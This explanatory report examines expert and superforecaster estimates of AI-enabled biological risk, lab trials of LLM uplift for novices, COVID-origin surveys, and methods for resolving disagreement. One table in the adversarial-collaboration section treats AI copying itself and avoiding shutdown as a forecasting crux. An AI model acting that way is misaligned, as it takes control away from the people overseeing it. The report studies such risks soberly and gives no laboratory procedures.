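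The study's definition of a catastrophe also did not require any deaths. IDM reports that the threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. One of the two categories includes help with biological weapons, but it also includes help with chemical weapons, so neither 12% is an estimate of biological risk.

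The estimates may also be too high. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that experts judged the chance of catastrophe to be above 5% in all 24 areas, even with efforts to reduce the risks. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 71%. The risks are not independent, and one disaster could fall into several categories, so the combined figure should be lower. But people who consider 24 dangers separately can easily give each a modest probability without noticing how high the combined probability becomes.

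Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that almost all the AI leaders and engineers its writers have asked in private name a killer pathogen as the AI risk that worries them most. In the 2022 tournament, however, both superforecasters and experts thought biological risk less likely to cause a catastrophe than either AI or nuclear weapons. These answers are compatible because the leaders and engineers were choosing among the dangers of AI, while the tournament treated AI and biology as separate categories. They were also naming what they feared most, which may be an unlikely event with terrible consequences.

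### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Security policy experts | Biological attack | Ten years | 32.6% (mean) |
| Williams, 2022 tournament | At most 14 biorisk experts | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | To 2100 | 10.25% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, 2025 | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
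| MIT FutureTech and Queensland, 2026 | 272 AI specialists | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or other major damage | 2025–2030 | 12%, or more than 20% without mitigation |

Each survey asked different people about a different event over a different period, so the last column is not evidence that experts became less worried until 2025 and then suddenly much more worried.

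Of the differences between these estimates, only the time periods are easy to adjust for. If the risk were the same every year, a 12% chance over five years would be about 2.5% a year, and 10.25% by 2100 would be about 0.14% a year. But forecasters who expect technology to change the danger do not think the risk is constant, so the 0.14% is probably an average of a lower risk now and a higher one later.

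Even after this adjustment, the two estimates are surprisingly close. The tournament's experts gave about half the annual probability that the 2025 experts did, for an event with a death threshold about 800 times higher. The tournament's experts, recruited in 2022, may have been more worried, or they may have thought that an engineered epidemic large enough to kill 100,000 people could well kill millions. The events also overlap only partly, since a terrorist who released an unmodified virus would cause a human-caused epidemic without an engineered pathogen.

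Righetti estimated 0.15% a year for small groups acting without a state, which is of the same order as the 2025 study's figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be, because he co-wrote the 2025 study and used data from a forecasting survey in his model. The best comparison would come from asking all the groups in the table the same question on the same day. The 2025 study did this with its experts and superforecasters, so their similar answers are more informative than any comparison between rows of the table.

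### What scientists think about the origin of COVID-19

Forecasts of rare epidemics may never be testable, but experts also disagree about an epidemic that has already happened. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues asked scientists how the virus first reached people. Ackerman, who also co-wrote the 2015 bioweapons study, worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. The team invited 1,138 scientists and received usable answers from 168 in 47 countries, mostly virologists and epidemiologists.

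On average, the experts surveyed put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and the chance of a research accident at 21%. A natural origin here means that the virus passed from an animal to a person outside research. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90%, because a minority gave much lower estimates that pulled the average down. Few of the experts held a view close to the 77% average. Forty-two put the chance of a natural origin at 96% or more, while 32 put it at 50% or less.

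Virologists have an obvious interest in the answer, yet their estimates did not differ significantly from those of epidemiologists. The two groups differed more about the future. On average, virologists put the chance that a laboratory accident would cause the next pandemic at 8%, while epidemiologists put it at 21%, according to Medical Brief's account of an article in Science. Self-interest could explain the gap, but so could virologists' greater knowledge of how laboratories work.

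The team also asked which documents the scientists knew. Only 22% said they were familiar with DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal from the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The US defence research agency DARPA rejected it, but many people who suspect a laboratory accident regard it as a blueprint for the virus. More of the scientists, a third, claimed to know a paper that did not exist, which the researchers had included to check whether people were answering honestly and carefully.

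Gilles Demaneuf, a data scientist who argues for a laboratory origin, concluded that at least 78% of the experts were very badly informed. That conclusion is too strong, because a virologist can know a lot about how viruses jump between species without having read one rejected proposal. Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, replied that familiarity with the documents did not correlate significantly with beliefs about the origin. But if a third of respondents claimed to know an invented paper, their other claims about their reading are also unreliable, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. The survey is better evidence of what scientists in these fields believe than of what they would conclude after studying the evidence.

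The sample has other weaknesses. Only 15% of those invited gave usable answers, and some invited scientists recommended others, who may have shared their views. The team excluded China and other countries that the campaign group Freedom House rates as not free, because scientists there might have been in danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* suspected that prominent scientists would not admit to a belief that could get them fired. The researchers had tried to prevent this by designing the survey so that even they could not link answers to names.

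More than 50 superforecasters discussed the same question online from December 2023 and put the chance of a natural origin at 74%, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). This is very close to the scientists' average, which suggests that the scientists' interests did not greatly distort their estimates. But both groups relied largely on the same public evidence, so if it is misleading, it would have skewed both groups' estimates.

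Beliefs about the origins of past epidemics also affect forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the institute planned to count a suspected laboratory escape by its probability, so a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event. If the scientists' 21% for COVID-19 counts as 0.21 of an event in the 75 years after the Second World War, and other suspected cases are left out, the base rate for a human-caused epidemic on that scale is about 0.28% a year. This happens to be close to the 2025 experts' median of 0.3%, though a different starting date would change it. The same calculation gives zero for someone certain that COVID-19 was natural and about 1.3% for someone certain that it came from a laboratory.

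## Did experimental results change experts' minds?

When the 46 experts made their forecasts for the 2025 survey, nobody had tested on a large scale whether LLMs help novices do real laboratory work. Active Site ran such a test that summer with 153 novices, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome before they learned it. Their answers show which parts of the problem specialists had misjudged and whether a surprising result changed their view of the risk.

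### Tests on paper and on screen

The first controlled studies, in 2024, covered only the planning stage. OpenAI found a slight advantage for people using GPT-4, but with 100 participants it was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. RAND had people play attackers and found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without an LLM. Chan and colleagues read the two studies as limited evidence of uplift. Both studies tested models that companies replaced long ago.

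By April 2025 LLMs had become much better at answering practical questions. SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions written with the help of 57 virologists. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and has to identify the most likely cause. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1%, the exact figures behind Moulange's comparison, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

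The virologists' score of 22% understates their ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must pick out all the true ones. On a question with five statements, somebody who judges each one correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only about 24% of the time. At 85% per statement, that rises to about 44%, so a modest advantage on each judgement can nearly double the score. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, which they probably would do at work.

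In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), some of the test's developers argue that public access to such models increases biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reason that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes used to have these skills, but hundreds of millions can now get them from an LLM. This assumes that a model's users gain the skills its score measures. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, told TIME only that the results made him a "little nervous".

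Zhang and colleagues tested how well novices perform with LLMs. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, some with LLMs and some without. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted.

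But the LLMs often did better alone than with a novice's help, so a participant who copied out the model's answer might have scored higher than one who tried to improve it. The study therefore measured mainly how much the models knew, and copying a model's answer does not complete a laboratory task. Smaller problems are that much of the evidence comes from only ten people and that participants knew when they were working without AI. Most of those doing the written tasks were also paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist without an LLM.

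### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless task with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the others. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

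The Los Alamos researchers think such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where AI helps and where it hinders. An earlier version of ChatGPT, for example, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations help to explain a result, but an official cannot use them to determine whether AI has doubled the number of people who succeed.

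The Active Site trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was large enough that it might answer the question. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a set of goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals.

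The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers chose completion of all three as their main measure before the trial began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. These safeguards matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the work.

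| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people out of 77 with LLMs and five out of 76 without. The LLM group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but only the difference for keeping cells alive came close to statistical significance. People with LLMs also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. However, this comparison is weaker because those who kept attending with an LLM may differ from those who kept attending without one.

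These results fit poorly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example of a skill people have to learn from others was judging whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed the cell task without a teacher or an LLM. Far fewer assembled the DNA correctly, which required choosing the right materials from a long list. Somebody could write down the right choices, but the LLMs often got them wrong.

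Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. During the trial, people with LLMs came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The second group had not used LLMs for the tasks, which is a reason for some caution about opinions of a tool from people who haven't tried it.

### What nine successes can rule out

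A null result, meaning one that is not statistically significant, does not show that LLMs have no effect. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. LLMs could therefore have lowered the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raised it to about 17%.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people in the LLM group had succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would probably have missed an effect of that size, which many specialists would consider worrying.

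The researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at least a little. This is useful evidence, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial had produced too few successes for their original one, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

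The model that gives 1.42 for a typical task estimates that LLMs make a person 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would give almost three, but that calculation is wrong because the average for a typical task need not apply to each of these three, and people who are good at one task are often good at the others.

The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for an average beginner with those models and eight weeks to work. It is weaker evidence about the unusual person who persists for a year, and Righetti's experts expected such people to account for most successes among science graduates. In other ways the trial was easier than reality. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project or have any reason to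 hide what they were doing.

Righetti was also a senior author of the trial. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, he suggests that the trial may understate what LLMs could do, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, participants who used LLMs more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. Practice may therefore matter less than Righetti suggests, although participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide some of the benefit.

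### Has anyone repeated it with newer models?

The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants in August, more than halfway through. All of these are now far behind the best models, so the success rates reflect the AI available in the summer of 2025 rather than at the end of 2026.

The November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found frequent wrong advice in the participants' conversations and compared the old models with newer ones. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague report that the newer models give more accurate advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. This is good evidence that one cause of failure is becoming less common. But the analysis included no new laboratory experiments, so it cannot show how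 many more novices would have succeeded with the better advice.

Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later that year, but Active Site does not appear to have published any results from it yet. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR says the main obstacle to running more is a shortage of people who can organise them. Righetti would like a trial about every six months, so that researchers can check whether scores on written tests still bear any relation to laboratory work.

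### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of the 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists overestimated how many people in each group would succeed. The table compares their median forecasts for the three core tasks with the result. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

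| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The trial clearly contradicts the forecast of a 27% success rate with LLMs. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The result shows that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. But they may still have been right that LLMs would roughly double the success rate, because a ratio of 2.3 lies inside the confidence interval.

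Parry and colleagues say that the virologists performed worst of the three groups. Their predicted success rates were the least accurate, but they also expected the smallest proportional effect from LLMs, and their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the Bayesian estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. (A ratio of two medians may not match what a typical virologist expected.) Their largest mistake was expecting three in ten novices to succeed with only the internet. A group that believed strongly in tacit knowledge should have expected fewer. Like the Russian weapons scientist whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley questioned, the virologists may have forgotten how much a beginner has to learn.

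The evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than experts do is weak. For the success rate with LLMs, comparing the virologists with everyone else gives a p-value of 0.065, and comparing the superforecasters with all the experts gives 0.239. For the internet-only rate, the same comparisons give 0.179 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also repeatedly drew new random samples from the existing answers, and the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of them. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, which seems generous if it could change in almost a quarter of the samples, though they also warn against drawing definitive conclusions.

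Another of their results supports them better. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If profession made no difference, a group of 15 would contain no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial. Anyone who underestimated how hard the tasks were would probably have done badly on many of the questions, which is why Calleo warns against seed questions that share a single surprise.

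Superforecasters may also have done well here only because they tend to give low numbers and the result was low. In the 2025 survey, their caution about AI progress led them to expect AI to match the top virology team years later than it did. Together, the two results suggest that superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would master written questions. They also seem to have overestimated how much that would help a novice, though by less than the experts did.

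### How far did they change their minds?

Before the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

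If people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. The downward movement is therefore probably real, but it is small compared with the initial disagreement. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

A small change in a forecast does not prove that the forecaster was stubborn. Suppose a forecaster initially puts the risk at 0.3% and attributes a third of it to novices who use LLMs, and the rest to accidents, states and trained groups. If the trial persuades them to halve the part due to novices, their total falls only to 0.25%. A forecaster who expects the models of 2028 to be much better than those in the trial could reasonably change nothing.

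The forecasters did treat this kind of trial as relevant. When they were asked to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of people with LLMs and 5% of those without completed the core tasks, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. As in the 2025 survey's conditional forecasts, a large increase in skill led to a much smaller increase in estimated risk.

Forecasts of the risk also covered a much narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of growing consensus, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result. Some may have moved towards the middle because of those forecasts, as can happen in a Delphi panel. This could also explain some of the nine increases, since a person who had said 0.005% would have seen that most others were more worried. The researchers could have separated the two causes by randomly assigning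 participants to see only the trial result, only the other forecasts, or both.

The new forecasts for a repeat of the trial also suggest that people stayed close to the number they had just seen. The median forecast for the LLM group in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. That is a narrow range, because with 77 people in the group, chance alone would often move the result by three percentage points either way. For 2030 the median was only 11%. Forecasters who had recently underestimated AI's progress on written tests may be making a similar mistake here, though this time a laboratory result supports their caution.

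### What each side should count against itself

A sceptic can reasonably say that about 95% of the beginners in the trial failed despite having free equipment, free materials and unfiltered AI models. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection also applies, because a novice may not notice a model's bad advice. On this reading, the result of the computer-based study is unsurprising, because difficulty answering questions was never what stopped people from making weapons.

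A specialist who is worried about the risk can accept all of the trial's results and still be worried. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but people with LLMs were still ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and newer models are more accurate. Righetti also thinks nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices completed the core tasks at all. Only nine out of 153 did, but a similar share of a large population would be many people. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks might gain more from LLMs than novices do.

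According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments, but every plan contained a mistake that would have made the experiment fail. This evidence about experts is just as open to both readings, because a worried specialist will focus on the speed and a sceptic on the mistakes.

Each side's explanation for the null result implies a prediction. If bad advice was the main problem, models that give good advice should help most with assembling DNA, where the advice was worst. A worried specialist should therefore lower their estimate if novices in a repeat study receive correct advice and still fail as often as before. A specialist who worries mainly about trained biologists should lower theirs if a trial finds that trained biologists complete no more laboratory work with an LLM than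 without one.

A sceptic should raise their estimate if a repeat of the trial produces results like those the forecasters imagined, with 25% of participants succeeding with LLMs and 5% without. They could fairly object that a dangerous virus may be harder to make than the harmless one in the trial, but they should say so before they see the result. Otherwise they could use this objection to reject any experiment, because no ethical one will use a dangerous virus. A sceptic who relies on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection should also change their mind if novices learn to notice and correct a model's mistakes.

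A null result would be evidence against the worried experts' view only if the trial were large enough. If 6.6% of people succeed without LLMs, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Giving participants more time might be cheaper than recruiting that many. If 20% could succeed without LLMs in a longer trial, about 90 people in each group would be enough.

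## How can someone state the other side's case fairly?

A sceptic and a worried specialist can agree in advance on what a trial would prove only if each knows what the other believes, and often they don't know this. Jason Kaelber, for example, placed Claus Wilke among those who think AI adds nothing to the best human expertise. That description leaves out Wilke's main argument, that a virus generally cannot be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious, so someone could refute the description without addressing what Wilke wrote.

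A steelman is the strongest version of a position the writer does not hold, stated so that the people who hold it accept it as theirs. Only they can say whether it has succeeded, so the writer has to ask them.

### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took four rules for criticism from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist, and published them in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. *Tools for thinking*, a post on kottke.org, quotes Dennett recommending them as the best antidote he knows to caricature. A critic should take these steps in order:

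1. Restate the other person's position so well that they wish they had put it that way themselves.
2. List any points of agreement, especially those that few other people share.
3. Mention anything learned from the other person.
4. Only then object.

A biosecurity specialist answering Wilke might first restate his comparison between seasonal flu and bird flu at least as clearly as he did. The specialist would then agree that nobody has shown that AI can design a pandemic virus, acknowledge having learned why bird flu spreads poorly between people, and only then bring up smallpox.

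Dennett offered the rules as advice, and no experiment seems to have tested all four together. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that writers almost never restate an opponent's view as well as the first rule asks, and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. But he finds it very valuable when he is reading and has to form a quick impression of an unfamiliar debate. Officials who read about AI and biology are usually in that situation.

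### The ideological Turing test

An opponent may accept a poor summary out of politeness. In Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check. He adapted the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, so that a person tries to pass for someone with the opposite political view. He offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. He proposed that the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who had said that conservatives could not explain liberal views, do the same among libertarians. Caplan warned that the test is fair only between people in the same field.

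Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal. He reports in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He says this was partly because they knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard, so a proper test has to hide who wrote what.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a larger study, in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they supported a party, half of them truthfully and half pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements about their own party. Strong partisans were as convincing as moderates. Writers could not predict how well their own statements would do, which is a good reason not to trust one's own feeling of having been fair.

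In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 British people to give three reasons for each side of a debate on Brexit, veganism or Covid vaccination. A person passed if real opponents agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with genuine ones. According to Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, between 54% and 71% passed. Those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. The test is therefore a promising measure of understanding, but this correlation does not show that practising it makes people fairer.

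Both experiments were fairly easy to pass. People in Britain had heard the arguments about Brexit many times, while few security analysts regularly hear virologists explain why they doubt the warnings about AI. Short statements also give a pretender few chances to make mistakes. In the American study, a statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Experimental History also mentions research by Mike Yeomans, who found that people did badly when pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. An hour of questions, as Caplan suggested, would be a better test for a technical subject.

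### Double crux

Someone can describe a position accurately and still not know which part of it matters most to the person who holds it. A point is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a type of conversation called double crux to find such points.

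Two people first state their disagreement precisely. Each then lists the claims their view depends on, and they look for one that is on both lists but that only one of them believes. They investigate that claim instead of arguing about the original question. If it is too vague to check, they repeat the process on it until they reach something they can look up or test.

Suppose a virologist opposes restrictions on chatbots and a security analyst supports them. The virologist would accept restrictions if novices with a current model could do real laboratory work, and the analyst would stop supporting them if novices could not. That question is a double crux, and a trial could settle it. But if the analyst is mainly worried about trained teams, the same trial could change only the virologist's mind.

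Double crux appears not to have been tested in a controlled trial. It also fits poorly with views that rest on several weak reasons, because no single claim would reverse the conclusion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, deal with this by measuring how much the answer to a question would be expected to change someone's forecast. In their example, Alice sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous ability by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI showed that ability and fall to 15.7% if it did not. They would count this question as a fairly good crux for Alice. An event that would change her mind completely, but that she thinks is almost impossible, would be a poor one.

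### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual academic exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which hardly anyone admits a mistake. He proposed adversarial collaboration instead. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines this as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

Under Kahneman's procedure, the opponents choose a neutral arbiter and plan a study together. Before it starts, each tells the arbiter which results would change their mind and how they would interpret unexpected ones. The arbiter keeps this record and controls the data. Everyone accepts that the first study may be inconclusive, so each side can propose a follow-up. They publish the results together, along with any remaining disagreements.

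Adversarial collaboration has a mixed record. In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, tested whether people reason better about probability when questions use frequencies, but they still disagreed about what the results meant. In 2023 Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, again with Mellers, largely resolved a dispute about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that it does for the least happy minority but not for most people. Opponents can also agree on a test when the subject is themselves. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes two studies of 6,181 Americans that tested three rival theories about which political groups are slowest to change their beliefs. Collaborations that collapse rarely lead to a paper, so the published ones probably make the method look better than it is.

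### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. According to its March 2024 report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them.

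For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on a forum. They also held video calls in pairs, usually with a moderator, and each had to summarise the other's view before the pair looked for cruxes. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments made during the project explain only part of this small change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited new attention to AI from politicians and the public.

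Poor understanding does not seem to explain why the groups still disagreed so much. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the arguments that side gave. But the researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. An ideological Turing test with blind judges would have been a stronger check. The groups also spent unequal time on the project, with a median of 80 hours for sceptics and 31 for concerned participants.

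The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The table gives each group's median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030.

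| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | 0.75% | 0.19% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters change their view of AI risk | 1.00% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change theirs | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |
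| Major powers go to war | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 18.9% |

The two groups mostly had different cruxes. The sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so progress towards lethal technologies mattered to them, but it did not matter to the concerned group. A change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would have greatly changed the concerned group's views but not the sceptics' views at all. Several popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030, were not cruxes for the median member of either group.

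Rosenberg and colleagues point out that logic partly explains why the forecasts moved so little. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The groups were also closer than the headline figures suggest, and much of their disagreement was about timing. When they were asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%.

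The results are discouraging for anyone hoping that discussion will bring specialists on AI and biology to agreement, but biology has some advantages. The institute's participants used events before 2030 to forecast the rest of the century, while the surveys on biological risk asked about 2028, so a test result in 2027 covers much more of the period in dispute. One of the sceptics' main objections, the difficulty of killing the last survivors, does not apply to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, as many laboratory scientists would.

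Even a good laboratory trial might not bring two specialists' estimates closer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a virologist puts the annual risk at 0.1% and an analyst puts it at 1%. They consider a trial that might find that a quarter of novices with an LLM can complete the work. The virologist thinks this result is 10% likely and would respond to it by raising the estimate to 0.5%. The analyst thinks it is 60% likely and would move to 1.3%. To be consistent, the virologist must then drop to about 0.06% if the result does not occur, and the analyst to 0.55%. If the result occurs, the gap shrinks from tenfold to less than threefold. If it does not, both estimates fall but stay about ten times apart, because the rest of the disagreement is about something else, such as states or intent.

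### The debate on the origin of COVID-19

Opponents in a judged debate do not have to agree at the end. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a group that calculates probabilities for disputed events. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* reports that Rootclaim put the probability that the Covid pandemic began with an accidental laboratory release at 89%. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a little-known reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepted. Miller argued for zoonosis, or a natural origin.

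*Did CoViD-19 come from a lab* sets out the terms of Rootclaim's debate on the origin of COVID-19. The two sides chose two judges together and debated in three sessions. Before each session they exchanged slides and written questions, and during it each side gave an opening statement of about 90 minutes and then answered the judges' questions. The biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin argued Rootclaim's side in the session on genetic evidence. After the debate, each judge had to choose separately between zoonosis, a laboratory leak and undecided, and in February 2024 both chose zoonosis.

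The format had strengths. Miller won without a famous name or an academic post, and both sides had days to prepare answers to specific objections, which is rare in a public argument. The recordings also let anyone else examine the case. But finding judges whom both sides trust can be hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* mentions that Wilf also accepted a similar offer from the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch, and that the two had spent a year trying to agree on judges.

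Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, disputes that the verdict reflected the evidence and argues that his side was penalised for steelmanning. He says his side never gave extremely low probabilities to evidence under its opponent's theory, while Miller did, and that when the judges could not decide between two numbers, they settled on something like an average.

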